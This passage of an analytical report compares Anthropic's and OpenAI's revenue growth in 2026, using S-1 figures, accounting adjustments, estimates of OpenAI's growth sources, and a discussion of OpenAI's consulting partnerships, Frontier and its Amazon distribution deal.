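The forecast was also lucky. Using Anthropic's growth rate between New Year and 12 February would have put the crossing in early April, and using its 36% growth in two weeks would have put it in mid-March. These dates are only three weeks apart because the revenue gap was already small. The choice of growth rate matters much more over longer periods. At 45% a month, Anthropic would have reached $123 billion by the end of July, almost twice the reported figure, and about $800 billion by the end of 2026.

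Projections based on Anthropic's slower periods were also too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, which implies growth of roughly 16% a month in the second half of that year. At that rate, it would have reached $12 billion by the end of February, but it reached $19 billion. Anthropic also underestimated its own growth, telling investors that the figure would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, when it exceeded $65 billion.

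Growth rates this high seldom last, because much of the growth comes from one-time changes. A company that gives all its programmers an AI coding tool may multiply its AI spending in a month, but it can't repeat that the next month. The supply of computing can also limit sales. According to Rijo's report on the filing, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic probably paid that premium because it hadn't reserved enough computing in advance.

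Competitors also respond. OpenAI's growth slowed to about 4% a month in the spring, then jumped to 19% a month in the summer, so its 8% was no better a guide to later growth than Anthropic's 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on OpenAI's impressive Astra model, users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and concerns about how another Claude model retains data. He also mentions claims that usage falls in the summer.

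### How cloud partners affect the crossing date

Anthropic counts its cloud partners' cut as revenue and OpenAI did not, so the 28 March crossing date compares Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue. The crossing comes later when both are measured the same way. On a net basis, Anthropic's figure falls by 7.5%, assuming that it sold 47% of its services through partners that kept 16% of those sales, as in 2025. On a gross basis, OpenAI's $25 billion becomes $33 billion, using the highest available estimate of Microsoft's cut.

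| Basis | Anthropic's figure at the end of February | OpenAI's figure at the end of February | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $19 billion | $25 billion | 28 March |
| Both net | $17.6 billion | $25 billion | 5 April |
| Both gross | $19 billion | $33 billion | 26 April |
| Both net, using OpenAI's $8 billion estimate | $13.9 billion | $25 billion | 29 April |

The last row uses the estimate by OpenAI's Denise Dresser that accounting inflated Anthropic's $30 billion by $8 billion, and reduces the February figure by the same 27%. Even then, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI only a month later, because it was gaining on OpenAI by 34% a month. The accounting difference mattered in April, when the two companies had nearly equal revenue, but much less by June.

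### Why Anthropic grew faster

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. In 2025, it made about $3.8 billion from usage-based sales and $789 million from subscriptions, Reuters reported, citing the confidential prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts usage-based sales to businesses at about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or 80%. At OpenAI, consumers still provided up to 60% of revenue in March.

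This matters because AI use per person rose sharply once models could carry out long tasks on their own. AI companies meter usage in tokens, short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, a programming task in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 (invented but realistic quantities) would cost $12.50. A programmer who ran four such tasks a day would spend $50 a day, while someone on a $20 monthly subscription pays the same amount however much they use it, up to the plan's limits. More use therefore raises API revenue immediately, but raises subscription revenue only if customers move to a more expensive plan or buy extra credits.

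This has gone furthest in programming. Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst for Anthropic's growth and says its annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion in February. That was about 18% of the $14 billion that Anthropic announced that month, so Claude Code alone can't explain most of the growth. But the Claude Code figure leaves out programming tools that other companies build on Claude. The Information reported that some investors guessed Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The guess is unconfirmed, but if it is right, programming made up far more of Anthropic's sales than the Claude Code figure suggests.

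The rest of Anthropic's growth came from large customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers that brought in more than $100,000 over twelve months rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. According to Rijo, more than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million.

The filing also gives net revenue retention of approximately 900%, which means that a group of existing customers spent about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure is representative of all its customers, roughly three quarters of its latest revenue came from customers it already had a year before, and their increased spending contributed more to growth than new customers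 did.

The different mix of customers doesn't fully explain the gap with OpenAI. Businesses provided a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March, or about $10 billion a year. Even if they had supplied all of the $3.6 billion that OpenAI added in January and February, its business revenue would have grown by about 56% in those two months, compared with 111% for Anthropic's total revenue. Anthropic must also have been winning business spending faster than OpenAI was, which fits The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI missed sales targets after losing ground with programmers and companies.

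### A smaller base and less certain revenue

Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to about $19 billion in January and February 2026, an increase almost three times as large as OpenAI's. A smaller base does make percentage growth higher, since adding $1 billion to $9 billion is growth of 11%, while adding it to OpenAI's $21.4 billion is less than 5%. But this explains only a small part of the difference. When OpenAI was close to Anthropic's starting size, at $10 billion in June 2025, it took almost seven months to reach $21.4 billion.

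Anthropic's reliance on a few customers was a more serious concern in 2025 than it is now. The Information reported that when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $4 billion, two customers accounted for about $1.2 billion of it, or 30%. For 2025 as a whole, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, according to 龙. If they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, they could have left easily, because both offer their users models from several companies. By 2026 no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, so growth had spread well beyond those two.

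Anthropic's customers can still stop spending quickly. Kahn reports that many of their contracts let them reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. Rolfes describes the revenue as repeatable "but not necessarily contractual", and mentions that Uber supposedly balked at a large AI bill. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum amount over several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of undelivered contracted sales, only two months of revenue at the $65 billion annual pace it reached in July. A retention rate of 900% suggests that customers value Claude highly, but it also means that most of their spending is less than a year old and hasn't been through a budget cut.

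Falling prices are another risk. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Growth in the previous quarter was 144%, so lower prices explain very little of the slowdown. Rolfes expects usage to rise faster than prices fall, and cites July data from Vercel, a web development platform that offers Claude. The average price per token there fell 13.6%, but the number of tokens rose 59%, so spending rose 37%.

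### Recorded revenue by quarter

Anthropic's S-1 reports quarterly revenue, which allows a comparison that doesn't depend on annualized figures. Revenue was $4,731 million in the first quarter of 2026, $11,555 million in the second and $16,956 million in the third. The third-quarter figure replaces the $16.8 billion that Anthropic gave investors on 14 October, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). These quarterly results are unaudited, but Anthropic is legally responsible for the contents of the S-1, whereas OpenAI's quarterly figures come from leaks.

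| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | OpenAI, by 20% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | Anthropic, by 72% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | Anthropic, by 70% |

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion over the nine months. OpenAI recorded $22.4 billion.

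Anthropic's lead since the second quarter is too large for gross reporting to explain. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. If that share also held in the third quarter and the cloud partners kept 16% of those sales, net reporting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by just under 8%.

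| Quarter of 2026 | Net: OpenAI | Net: Anthropic | Gross: OpenAI | Gross: Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.4 billion | $7.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.7 billion | $9.2 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $15.7 billion | $15.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

The gross figures for OpenAI are deliberately high. For the first two quarters, they are based on the assumption that customers were spending $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter, on its models through Azure, the maximum implied by Semafor's April report. The table adds 80% of that quarterly amount to the first quarter, because OpenAI was receiving the other 20% from Microsoft, and all of it to the second, because those payments stopped around April. The third-quarter figure is based on assumed spending of $20 billion a year through all partners, enough to account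 for the whole gap between the $50 billion and $70 billion figures reported in the autumn. Anthropic is still ahead in the second and third quarters.

OpenAI would have led on a net basis only if Anthropic's partners had kept more than 87% of what customers paid in the second quarter and more than 85% in the third. No reported Anthropic contract gives partners close to that share, and even Microsoft kept only 80% of its sales of OpenAI's models.

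OpenAI clearly led Anthropic in the first quarter on both annualized and recorded revenue, but Anthropic probably overtook it before the quarter ended. Anthropic recorded $4.7 billion in first-quarter revenue, while its annualized figures imply only about $4.0 billion if it grew steadily between them. The likely reason is that annualized figures lag. Sales over the past four weeks show, on average, how a company was doing two weeks ago, and sales growing 45% a month rise by almost a fifth in two weeks. OpenAI grew too slowly for this lag to matter much, and its recorded revenue was about 6% lower than its annualized figures implied.

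After adjustment to fit the companies' recorded revenue, the February figures for annualized revenue are about $21.7 billion for Anthropic and $23.5 billion for OpenAI. At the growth rates of the time, Anthropic would have closed that gap in about eight days, or roughly 16 days on a net basis. This rough estimate suggests that Anthropic's daily sales overtook OpenAI's in the first half of March, soon after The Information reported that OpenAI was still ahead.

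Neither company has clearly grown faster since the summer. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue rose by 49% and Anthropic's by 47%, a difference small enough to come from rounding, although Anthropic added $5.4 billion and OpenAI $3.3 billion. Their annualized revenue also grew at similar rates. Anthropic's $65 billion was about 62% higher than OpenAI's August figure of more than $40 billion, from a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's $81 billion in the November filing was also 62% higher than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI was reported to have in the autumn.

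Ehsan describes the latest increase as a startling one-month surge, which would mean that much of the rise from $65 billion came in October. Mowshowitz had predicted in late October that Anthropic's growth would pick up again. Anthropic was more cautious in the filing, writing that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period".

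## What drove OpenAI's growth in early 2026

None of the public accounts of the March story explains why OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by $3.6 billion in two months. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Skyrockets Beyond $25 Billion* (Sen, 2026) mentions the company's expansion into business sales right after the 17% increase but does not connect the two. In May, The Information credited the coding agent Codex, business sales and advertising tests with helping to drive first-quarter results, according to PYMNTS, and its headline included the phrase "Boosted by Codex". The list includes no amounts and omits consumer subscriptions, which were bringing in more money than everything else combined.

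One way to test the candidates is to calculate how much of each product OpenAI would have had to sell to account for the growth. The table uses US list prices, except for ChatGPT Go, where it uses the lower foreign price, and counts twelve payments a year. The API price is an invented average because OpenAI's models vary widely in price.

| Source of income | Price | Extra sales that make $1 billion a year | Extra sales that make $3.6 billion |
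|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go outside the US | About $5 a month | 16.7 million subscribers | 60 million |
| ChatGPT Go in the US | $8 a month | 10.4 million subscribers | 37.5 million |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | 4.2 million subscribers | 15 million |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 a month | 417,000 subscribers | 1.5 million |
| ChatGPT Business | $25 a month | 3.3 million seats | 12 million |
| API | $0.50 per million tokens (invented) | 3.8 billion tokens a minute | 13.7 billion |

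### Consumer subscriptions

For three years OpenAI earned most of its revenue from people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. About 35 million people paid for Plus or the $200 Pro plan in July 2025, according to Channels TV's *OpenAI Projects 220-Million-Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*. By the end of the year OpenAI had about 47 million paying consumers, with 44 million on Plus and 3 million on Go, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%*.

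On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* that it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. It did not say how many people had cancelled. PYMNTS puts the first-quarter total at 55 million. If OpenAI reached that total at the end of March and grew steadily, it had gained about 5 million subscribers by the end of February.

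Five million people on Plus would add $1.2 billion a year. The same number on Go would add $0.5 billion at the US price, or $0.3 billion at $5 a month. Even if all 8 million of the quarter's new subscribers had joined by the end of February and chosen Plus, they would have added $1.9 billion, only about half of the increase.

Many subscribers probably chose ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI extended to the US and every other ChatGPT market on 16 January. OpenAI described Go as its fastest-growing plan in *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Constellation Research asked at the time whether Plus subscribers would downgrade to it. Each US subscriber who did would cost OpenAI $144 a year in revenue.

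OpenAI expected tens of millions of subscribers to move from Plus to Go. At the start of the year it forecast that Plus would fall to about 9 million subscribers in 2026 while Go rose to 112 million, The Information reported. At list prices, yearly income from Plus would drop from $10.6 billion to $2.2 billion, and income from Go would rise from less than $0.3 billion to between $6.7 billion and $10.8 billion, depending on where the subscribers lived. Together the two plans would bring in between $8.9 billion and $12.9 billion, compared with just under $11 billion before. OpenAI was therefore planning for roughly flat income from its two main consumer plans and hoping to make its money from the ads that Go subscribers see. A forecast for the whole year can't show what happened in February, but it makes subscriptions unlikely to have been the main source of growth.

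Upgrades to Pro could have helped, since each subscriber who moves up from Plus pays an extra $2,160 a year. In the same forecast, the number of Pro users doubles in 2026 but is still less than 1% of 122 million subscribers. That implies at most about 600,000 Pro users at the start of the year. If growth was even through the year, Pro upgrades added at most about $0.2 billion in annualized revenue in January and February.

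February's short length may also have exaggerated consumer revenue growth, if OpenAI counts payments as they arrive. Every monthly subscriber pays during February, but only about 90% pay during the last 28 days of December, so subscription revenue would appear to grow by 11% without any new subscribers. That would add up to $1.4 billion of annualized revenue, assuming subscriptions made up 60% of the December figure.

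### Business seats

OpenAI announced that it had more than 9 million paying business users in late February. It had 3 million in June 2025, according to a news report that Willison quotes in *OpenAI revenue*. If the number grew by a constant percentage each month, about 2 million of those users joined in January and February, or about 1.4 million if it grew by a constant amount.

Constellation Research lists ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies, at $25 a month. At that price, the new users would add between $0.4 billion and $0.6 billion a year. Larger companies negotiate their own prices, so the true amount could be higher or lower. But seats alone can't explain the increase, because OpenAI would have needed 12 million new seats in two months and had only about 9 million in total.

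At $25 a month each, the 9 million seats would account for $2.7 billion of the about $10 billion a year that business customers were bringing in. Most of the rest presumably came from the API, with some from more expensive enterprise contracts and from usage charges on top of seats.

### API usage

The API is the best-documented single source of growth. In January, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's API business had added more than $1 billion in annualized revenue in the past month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. That is more than a quarter of the $3.6 billion increase. Part of that month may have fallen in December, before the period began, and an executive is more likely to announce a good month than an ordinary one. If the API grew as fast in the following month, it added about $2 billion over the two months, but OpenAI has not reported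 a second such month.

OpenAI wrote on 31 March that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 7.9 quadrillion a year. At a hypothetical average price of $0.50 per million tokens, that volume would bring in $3.9 billion a year, and another $1 billion would require about a quarter more usage. Usage could believably grow that much in a month or two because OpenAI's customers were starting to run coding agents.

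OpenAI's own research also shows a sharp rise in usage in early 2026. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) describes a graph of output tokens, the text that the models write, which is almost flat until January 2026 and then climbs steeply until it ends in March. OpenAI attributed the growth to new clients and to heavier use by existing ones. The flat stretch may be misleading, because exponential growth looks flat at first on a linear scale. The graph also measures tokens rather than revenue, and customers with fixed subscriptions can use more tokens without paying more.

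In January, Friar said OpenAI's revenue had tracked its computing capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and argued that more capacity would have brought in more customers sooner. Her figures work out to roughly $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in all three years. At that rate, another $3.6 billion would have needed about a third of a gigawatt. Three yearly figures can't show whether capacity drove revenue or the reverse, since a company that expects more demand also rents more computers. Extra capacity also earns money only if someone pays to use it, and Friar's explanation doesn't cover who the buyers were.

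### Codex

According to OpenAI, Codex, its counterpart to Claude Code, had 1.6 million weekly users in late February, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, dates the tripling from the release of a new model, GPT-5.3 Codex, in early February, and reports that the number of tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users by the end of March.

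Codex gained roughly 1.1 million users in the two months. If each brought in an extra $20 a month, they would have added less than $0.3 billion a year; at $200 a month, they would have added $2.6 billion. To account for the whole $3.6 billion increase, each would have had to pay more than $270 a month.

A comparison with Claude Code gives a higher estimate. Codex had 40% as many users as Claude Code in January, up from 5% the previous September, according to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. Claude Code's annualized revenue was about $2.5 billion in February, so if Codex earned as much per user, its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year. If that revenue then tripled along with users, Codex added $2 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because people can use Codex through an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, and existing subscribers who try it increase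 the user count without adding revenue. PYMNTS noted that demand for Codex later led OpenAI to introduce a mid-priced subscription, which suggests that OpenAI could have earned more from heavy users than it did under the old plans.

The quarterly figures are another reason to doubt that Codex was responsible for billions of dollars of February's growth. Codex usage was growing by more than 70% a month at the end of March, according to OpenAI, so if Codex had added that much revenue in February, March should have been much stronger. But January and March averaged 11% below February's pace, so a strong March would mean that January revenue had fallen well below December's.

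Codex may have grown in March while consumer revenue shrank. On 28 February, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, and Kahn describes calls to boycott ChatGPT and a surge in Claude downloads. The boycott came too late to affect the February figure. It may have hurt March revenue, though the subscriber total still rose over the quarter.

### Advertising and other income

Advertising contributed almost nothing to the $25 billion. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, less than three weeks before the end of the month, with logged-in US adults who used the free version or Go, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit $100M in six weeks*. In late March, an OpenAI spokesperson said the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). If sales rose steadily from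 zero, annualized ad revenue at the end of February was just under $50 million, or a little over 1% of the increase in OpenAI's annualized revenue. Even $100 million would be less than 3% of the increase.

OpenAI kept the ad test small. About 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, and OpenAI had just over 600 advertisers. The company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, Mills reported in April. In August, annualized ad revenue was still only approaching $1 billion, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, so OpenAI looks unlikely to meet its 2026 target.

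OpenAI also received money from two large corporate partners in 2025, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, according to the audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. If all of SoftBank's money was revenue, SoftBank supplied nearly 7% of OpenAI's sales that year. A single new contract of that size could noticeably raise annualized revenue, but none was reported in January or February.

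The Microsoft payment casts further doubt on Semafor's estimate of Azure sales. If the $303 million was OpenAI's 20% share, customers spent only about $1.5 billion on its models through Azure in 2025, while Semafor's report implied an annual pace of up to $10 billion for April 2026. Azure sales may have grown quickly, or the two companies may have settled some of what they owed each other without a payment. If neither happened, the $10 billion upper estimate was far too high.

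### Subscribers or business customers

The estimates can be added up, with Codex left out because its revenue is already part of subscriptions, seats and API usage.

| Source | Estimated increase in annualized revenue | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| New consumer subscribers | $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion | 5 million people, all on Go at $5 or all on Plus |
| Upgrades to Pro | About $0.2 billion | The number of Pro users doubles evenly over 2026 |
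| Business seats | $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion | Growth since June 2025 continued |
| API | $1 billion to $2 billion | Altman's rate lasted for one month or two |
| Advertising | Less than $0.05 billion | Sales rose steadily after the launch |
| Total | $1.9 billion to $4 billion | |

The reported $3.6 billion increase is near the top of this range. It would require nearly two months of API growth at Altman's rate and many new subscribers paying full price. Without the unusually strong last week of February, though, annualized revenue would have been about $23.3 billion. The lowest estimates in the table are enough to explain that smaller increase of $1.9 billion.

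By this count, business customers added more revenue than consumers, with $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion from seats and the API compared with at most about $1.5 billion from consumers. That depends on Altman's $1 billion figure, however. If half of it came before the new year and API growth then slowed, consumers could have added more.

Business customers provided roughly 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to an article in The Information that Parekh quotes. Friar later told shareholders that OpenAI had "entered the year at 60-40", and on 31 March OpenAI put the business share at "more than 40%". If the share was exactly 40% in December, businesses accounted for $8.6 billion of annualized revenue and consumers for $12.8 billion. How much each group added by February depends on how much the share had changed by then.

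| Business share at the end of February | Added by businesses | Added by consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 41.4% | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 43% | $2.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 45% | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |

If businesses' share of revenue rose from 40% to more than about 41.4% in February, they added more revenue than consumers did, but "more than 40%" is too vague to show whether that happened. The starting share is also a round number. If it was really 39%, businesses would have added more than consumers at any February share above about 40.6%.

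OpenAI also said in March that business revenue was on track to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. If the business share of revenue had risen steadily from 40% to 50% over twelve months, it would have been 41.7% in February, and businesses would have supplied 52% of the growth. Business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue by August. If the share had risen steadily to 50% by mid-August, it would have been about 42.7% in February, and businesses would have supplied nearly three fifths of the growth.

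Consumers could have driven the growth only if many people upgraded to Pro or if the calendar inflated February's subscription revenue. They were still the larger group, new subscribers were arriving in record numbers, and the split between consumer and business revenue had hardly changed by March. But if the split had not changed at all, consumers would have added $2.2 billion in annualized revenue. That is equivalent to 9 million new Plus subscribers, and OpenAI gained about 8 million subscribers of all kinds in the entire quarter.

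The strongest evidence against the view that business sales drove OpenAI's growth comes from Ramp, which handles other companies' expenses. Kahn reports that OpenAI's share of spending on AI chatbots among Ramp's business customers fell from almost 90% to about 35% in the year to February, while Anthropic's rose to more than 60%. But OpenAI's sales to these customers could still have grown if total spending rose fast enough. A hypothetical fourfold rise in total spending, for example, would have increased them by 56%. Ramp's data are therefore good evidence that Anthropic was winning most of the new business, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI was winning little.

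Business customers probably supplied somewhat more than half of the growth, mostly through the API, and consumers most of the rest. Codex may have contributed more than revenue breakdowns can show, because some people will have bought a $20 ChatGPT subscription to use it for coding, and that money counts as consumer revenue.

Deciding between these explanations would require OpenAI to publish its revenue for the four weeks behind the December figure and the four weeks behind the February one, split into Go, Plus, Pro, business seats, API usage and everything else. If the three consumer plans accounted for more than $1.8 billion of the increase, most of the growth came from consumer subscriptions. Measuring Codex's contribution would also require figures for what customers paid for Codex usage directly and how many subscribers joined or upgraded to get it. The audited accounts for 2025, as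 Zitron published them, give only one revenue total for all of these products.

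## OpenAI's partnerships with consulting firms and its sales to companies

OpenAI's partnerships with four large consulting firms, announced on 23 February 2026, came too late to explain the 17% growth reported in March. The four weeks of sales used to calculate the $25 billion probably ended on 28 February, and large companies rarely buy and install software of this kind in under a week. Frontier, the product the consultants were going to install, was also open only to a limited set of customers.

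The consulting firms may have added a little to February's revenue as customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), Accenture had already begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff. If that means 50,000 people at $25 a month each, the list price of the plan for smaller companies, Accenture was paying OpenAI $15 million a year. That is 0.4% of the $3.6 billion increase in annualized revenue in January and February.

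### Why AI pilots stall

A pilot is a small trial of a new tool, usually by one team for a few weeks. Many companies have piloted AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, but never put them into daily use. A pilot can succeed because staff pick tidy examples, someone copies the data across by hand, and an enthusiast checks every answer. Those conditions don't last in daily use, when the agent needs live access to the company's records and has to handle awkward cases without anyone watching each step.

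When it launched Frontier on 5 February, OpenAI (2026) described a growing gap between what models can do and what companies manage to deploy. Each agent can access only some of a company's data, so adding another may create more work than it saves. In Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026), Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said most companies still lacked a simple way to use agents in their business.

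OpenAI blames the gap on how companies build and run agents, not on the intelligence of the models. As a seller of models, OpenAI has an interest in this explanation. It leaves out that companies also have good reason to drop a pilot when the agent makes too many mistakes or saves less than it costs. Consultants can reorganize a company's work and connect its systems, but they can't make OpenAI's models more accurate or cheaper, so how much they can help depends on whether OpenAI's explanation is right.

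### The four firms and Frontier

OpenAI signed multi-year partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. BCG and McKinsey mainly advise executives, while Accenture and Capgemini also do the technical work.

| Firm | Role in OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|
| McKinsey | Helps leaders decide where to use AI and how to reorganize work around it. QuantumBlack, its AI arm, builds agents into the client's most valuable processes. |
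| BCG | Fits AI plans to the client's strategy, governance and staff incentives. BCG X, its technology unit, builds and installs the tools. |
| Accenture | Covers the whole project, from strategy and updating old data systems to running the agents in the long term. |
| Capgemini | Connects Frontier to the client's cloud, software and data, and sets up the routines for running agents reliably. |

Each firm is creating a dedicated team, whose members OpenAI will certify. OpenAI gives them technical help, advance notice of its product plans and access to its researchers. OpenAI's own "forward deployed engineers" also work alongside the customer's staff to build agents and get them running. These engineers tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short.

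All of them are installing Frontier, software that connects a company's databases, customer records and internal applications so that every agent can use the same information. It gives agents a place to run code and work with files, tools for checking the quality of their work, and an identity with set permissions, much like an employee's login. A company can use it to manage agents from OpenAI and other suppliers as well as those it built itself. A customer could therefore pay OpenAI for Frontier while running some of its agents on a competitor's models.

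In its announcement, OpenAI did not disclose whether it pays the consulting firms or they pay it, nor how much revenue it expects from them. It also gave no price for Frontier and did not mention exclusivity. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and the French company Mistral. The partnerships are therefore very unlikely to be exclusive, and a McKinsey consultant who advises a client to use agents may recommend Anthropic's Claude.

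TechInformed reports that Dresser told CNBC OpenAI had turned to consulting firms because they already had deep relationships with the businesses it needed to reach. But Fortune (2026) expected tension between the consulting firms and makers of business software, since customers might choose Frontier over those makers' products. Consulting firms earn a lot of money installing that software, so they have little reason to promote Frontier where it would replace those products.

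### A deployment from start to finish

A retailer that receives 50,000 customer complaints a month might want an AI agent to handle them. The agent would look up each customer's record, check the company's policies, file the update and pass the case to a person if it couldn't resolve it. OpenAI uses a similar task to explain Frontier.

The retailer's executives first choose which work to change, probably with advice from McKinsey or BCG. They may pick a task that looks impressive in a presentation but seldom comes up, or one whose real rules only experienced staff know. An agent that works well but is rarely used is a sign that they chose the wrong task.

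Accenture or Capgemini then works with the retailer's IT department, which has to approve the permissions, to connect the agent to the retailer's data. An agent with too little access will pass most complaints to a person, and the retailer will notice within days. Too much access is more dangerous and harder to spot. The agent might issue unauthorized refunds or show one customer another's address, and nobody may find out until an audit or a complaint.

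Next, OpenAI's engineers, the consultants and the retailer's staff build and test the agent. A pilot is most misleading at this stage, because small error rates add up over several steps. If the agent gets each of its four steps right 95% of the time, and errors in one step don't affect the others, it handles a whole complaint correctly only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ = 0.81). A pilot with 200 complaints would have about 37 mistakes, which a few attentive people can catch and fix, but 50,000 complaints a month would produce more than 9,000. Raising the success rate at each step to 99% would cut the monthly mistakes to about 2,000. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) makes a similar point about longer tasks, calling reliable operation over time harder than the reasoning itself.

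The consultants also train the retailer's staff and redesign their jobs. Some employees will distrust the agent and redo all its work, so complaints will take as long to handle as before. Others will approve whatever it suggests. Complaints will then close quickly, which looks like success at first, but customers whose problems remain will soon write again.

Finally, the result has to be measured. Frontier includes tools for judging an agent's work, but the retailer should decide what counts as success, because OpenAI and the consultants both benefit from a favorable answer. The most common mistake is probably not recording how things worked before the agent was introduced. Another is counting saved hours as a gain when payroll and sales haven't changed. The retailer could avoid both by randomly assigning half of its complaints to the agent and half to staff for a month, then comparing costs,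 repeat complaints and refunds.

### Who earns money from a deployment

Consultants normally charge for their time, and OpenAI charges mostly for seats and usage, so they earn money at different stages.

| Stage | OpenAI's likely income | Consulting firm's likely income |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the work | None | Fees for advice |
| Connecting data and permissions | Perhaps a charge for Frontier | Fees for technical work |
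| Building and testing | A little usage, perhaps a charge for its engineers | Fees for technical work |
| Training staff | Seats, if staff also get ChatGPT | Fees for training |
| Daily use | Usage and seats for as long as the customer stays | Fees only if it helps run the agent |

A consulting firm can profit from a pilot that never leads to regular use, unless its fee depends on the result. But OpenAI earns most of its money only if the client uses the agent daily, so any revenue from the partnerships would come months after the contracts are signed.

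One deployment may also bring OpenAI little revenue. The average price businesses paid for AI had fallen to $0.68 per million tokens by September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. If the retailer's agent reads and writes 200,000 tokens per complaint (an invented but fairly generous figure), it uses 10 billion tokens a month. At the average price Ramp reported, the retailer would pay $6,800 a month, or about $82,000 a year. A $1 million consulting project (also invented) would bring the consultants about 12 times what OpenAI would earn in the first year.

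OpenAI would need more than 12,000 customers like this retailer to add $1 billion to its annualized revenue. It could earn more from each by charging for Frontier or selling a more expensive model, and a retailer happy with one agent may add ten others. But installing an agent takes many hours of skilled work, and the revenue from its usage may not cover the cost. This may be why OpenAI would rather leave most of the labor to outside firms.

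### Sales through Amazon

On 27 February, four days after announcing the consulting partnerships, OpenAI announced a second way to reach large companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies would also build a "stateful runtime environment" for AWS customers and offer it through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models from several developers.

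The word "stateful" mattered because of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. With a stateless API, the customer's software has to send the model everything it needs with each request. A stateful environment keeps track of earlier steps, files and permissions, which suits an agent that works on one task for hours. Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* reports that stateless access to OpenAI's models remained exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon could therefore sell the new environment but not the plain API that most developers were used to.

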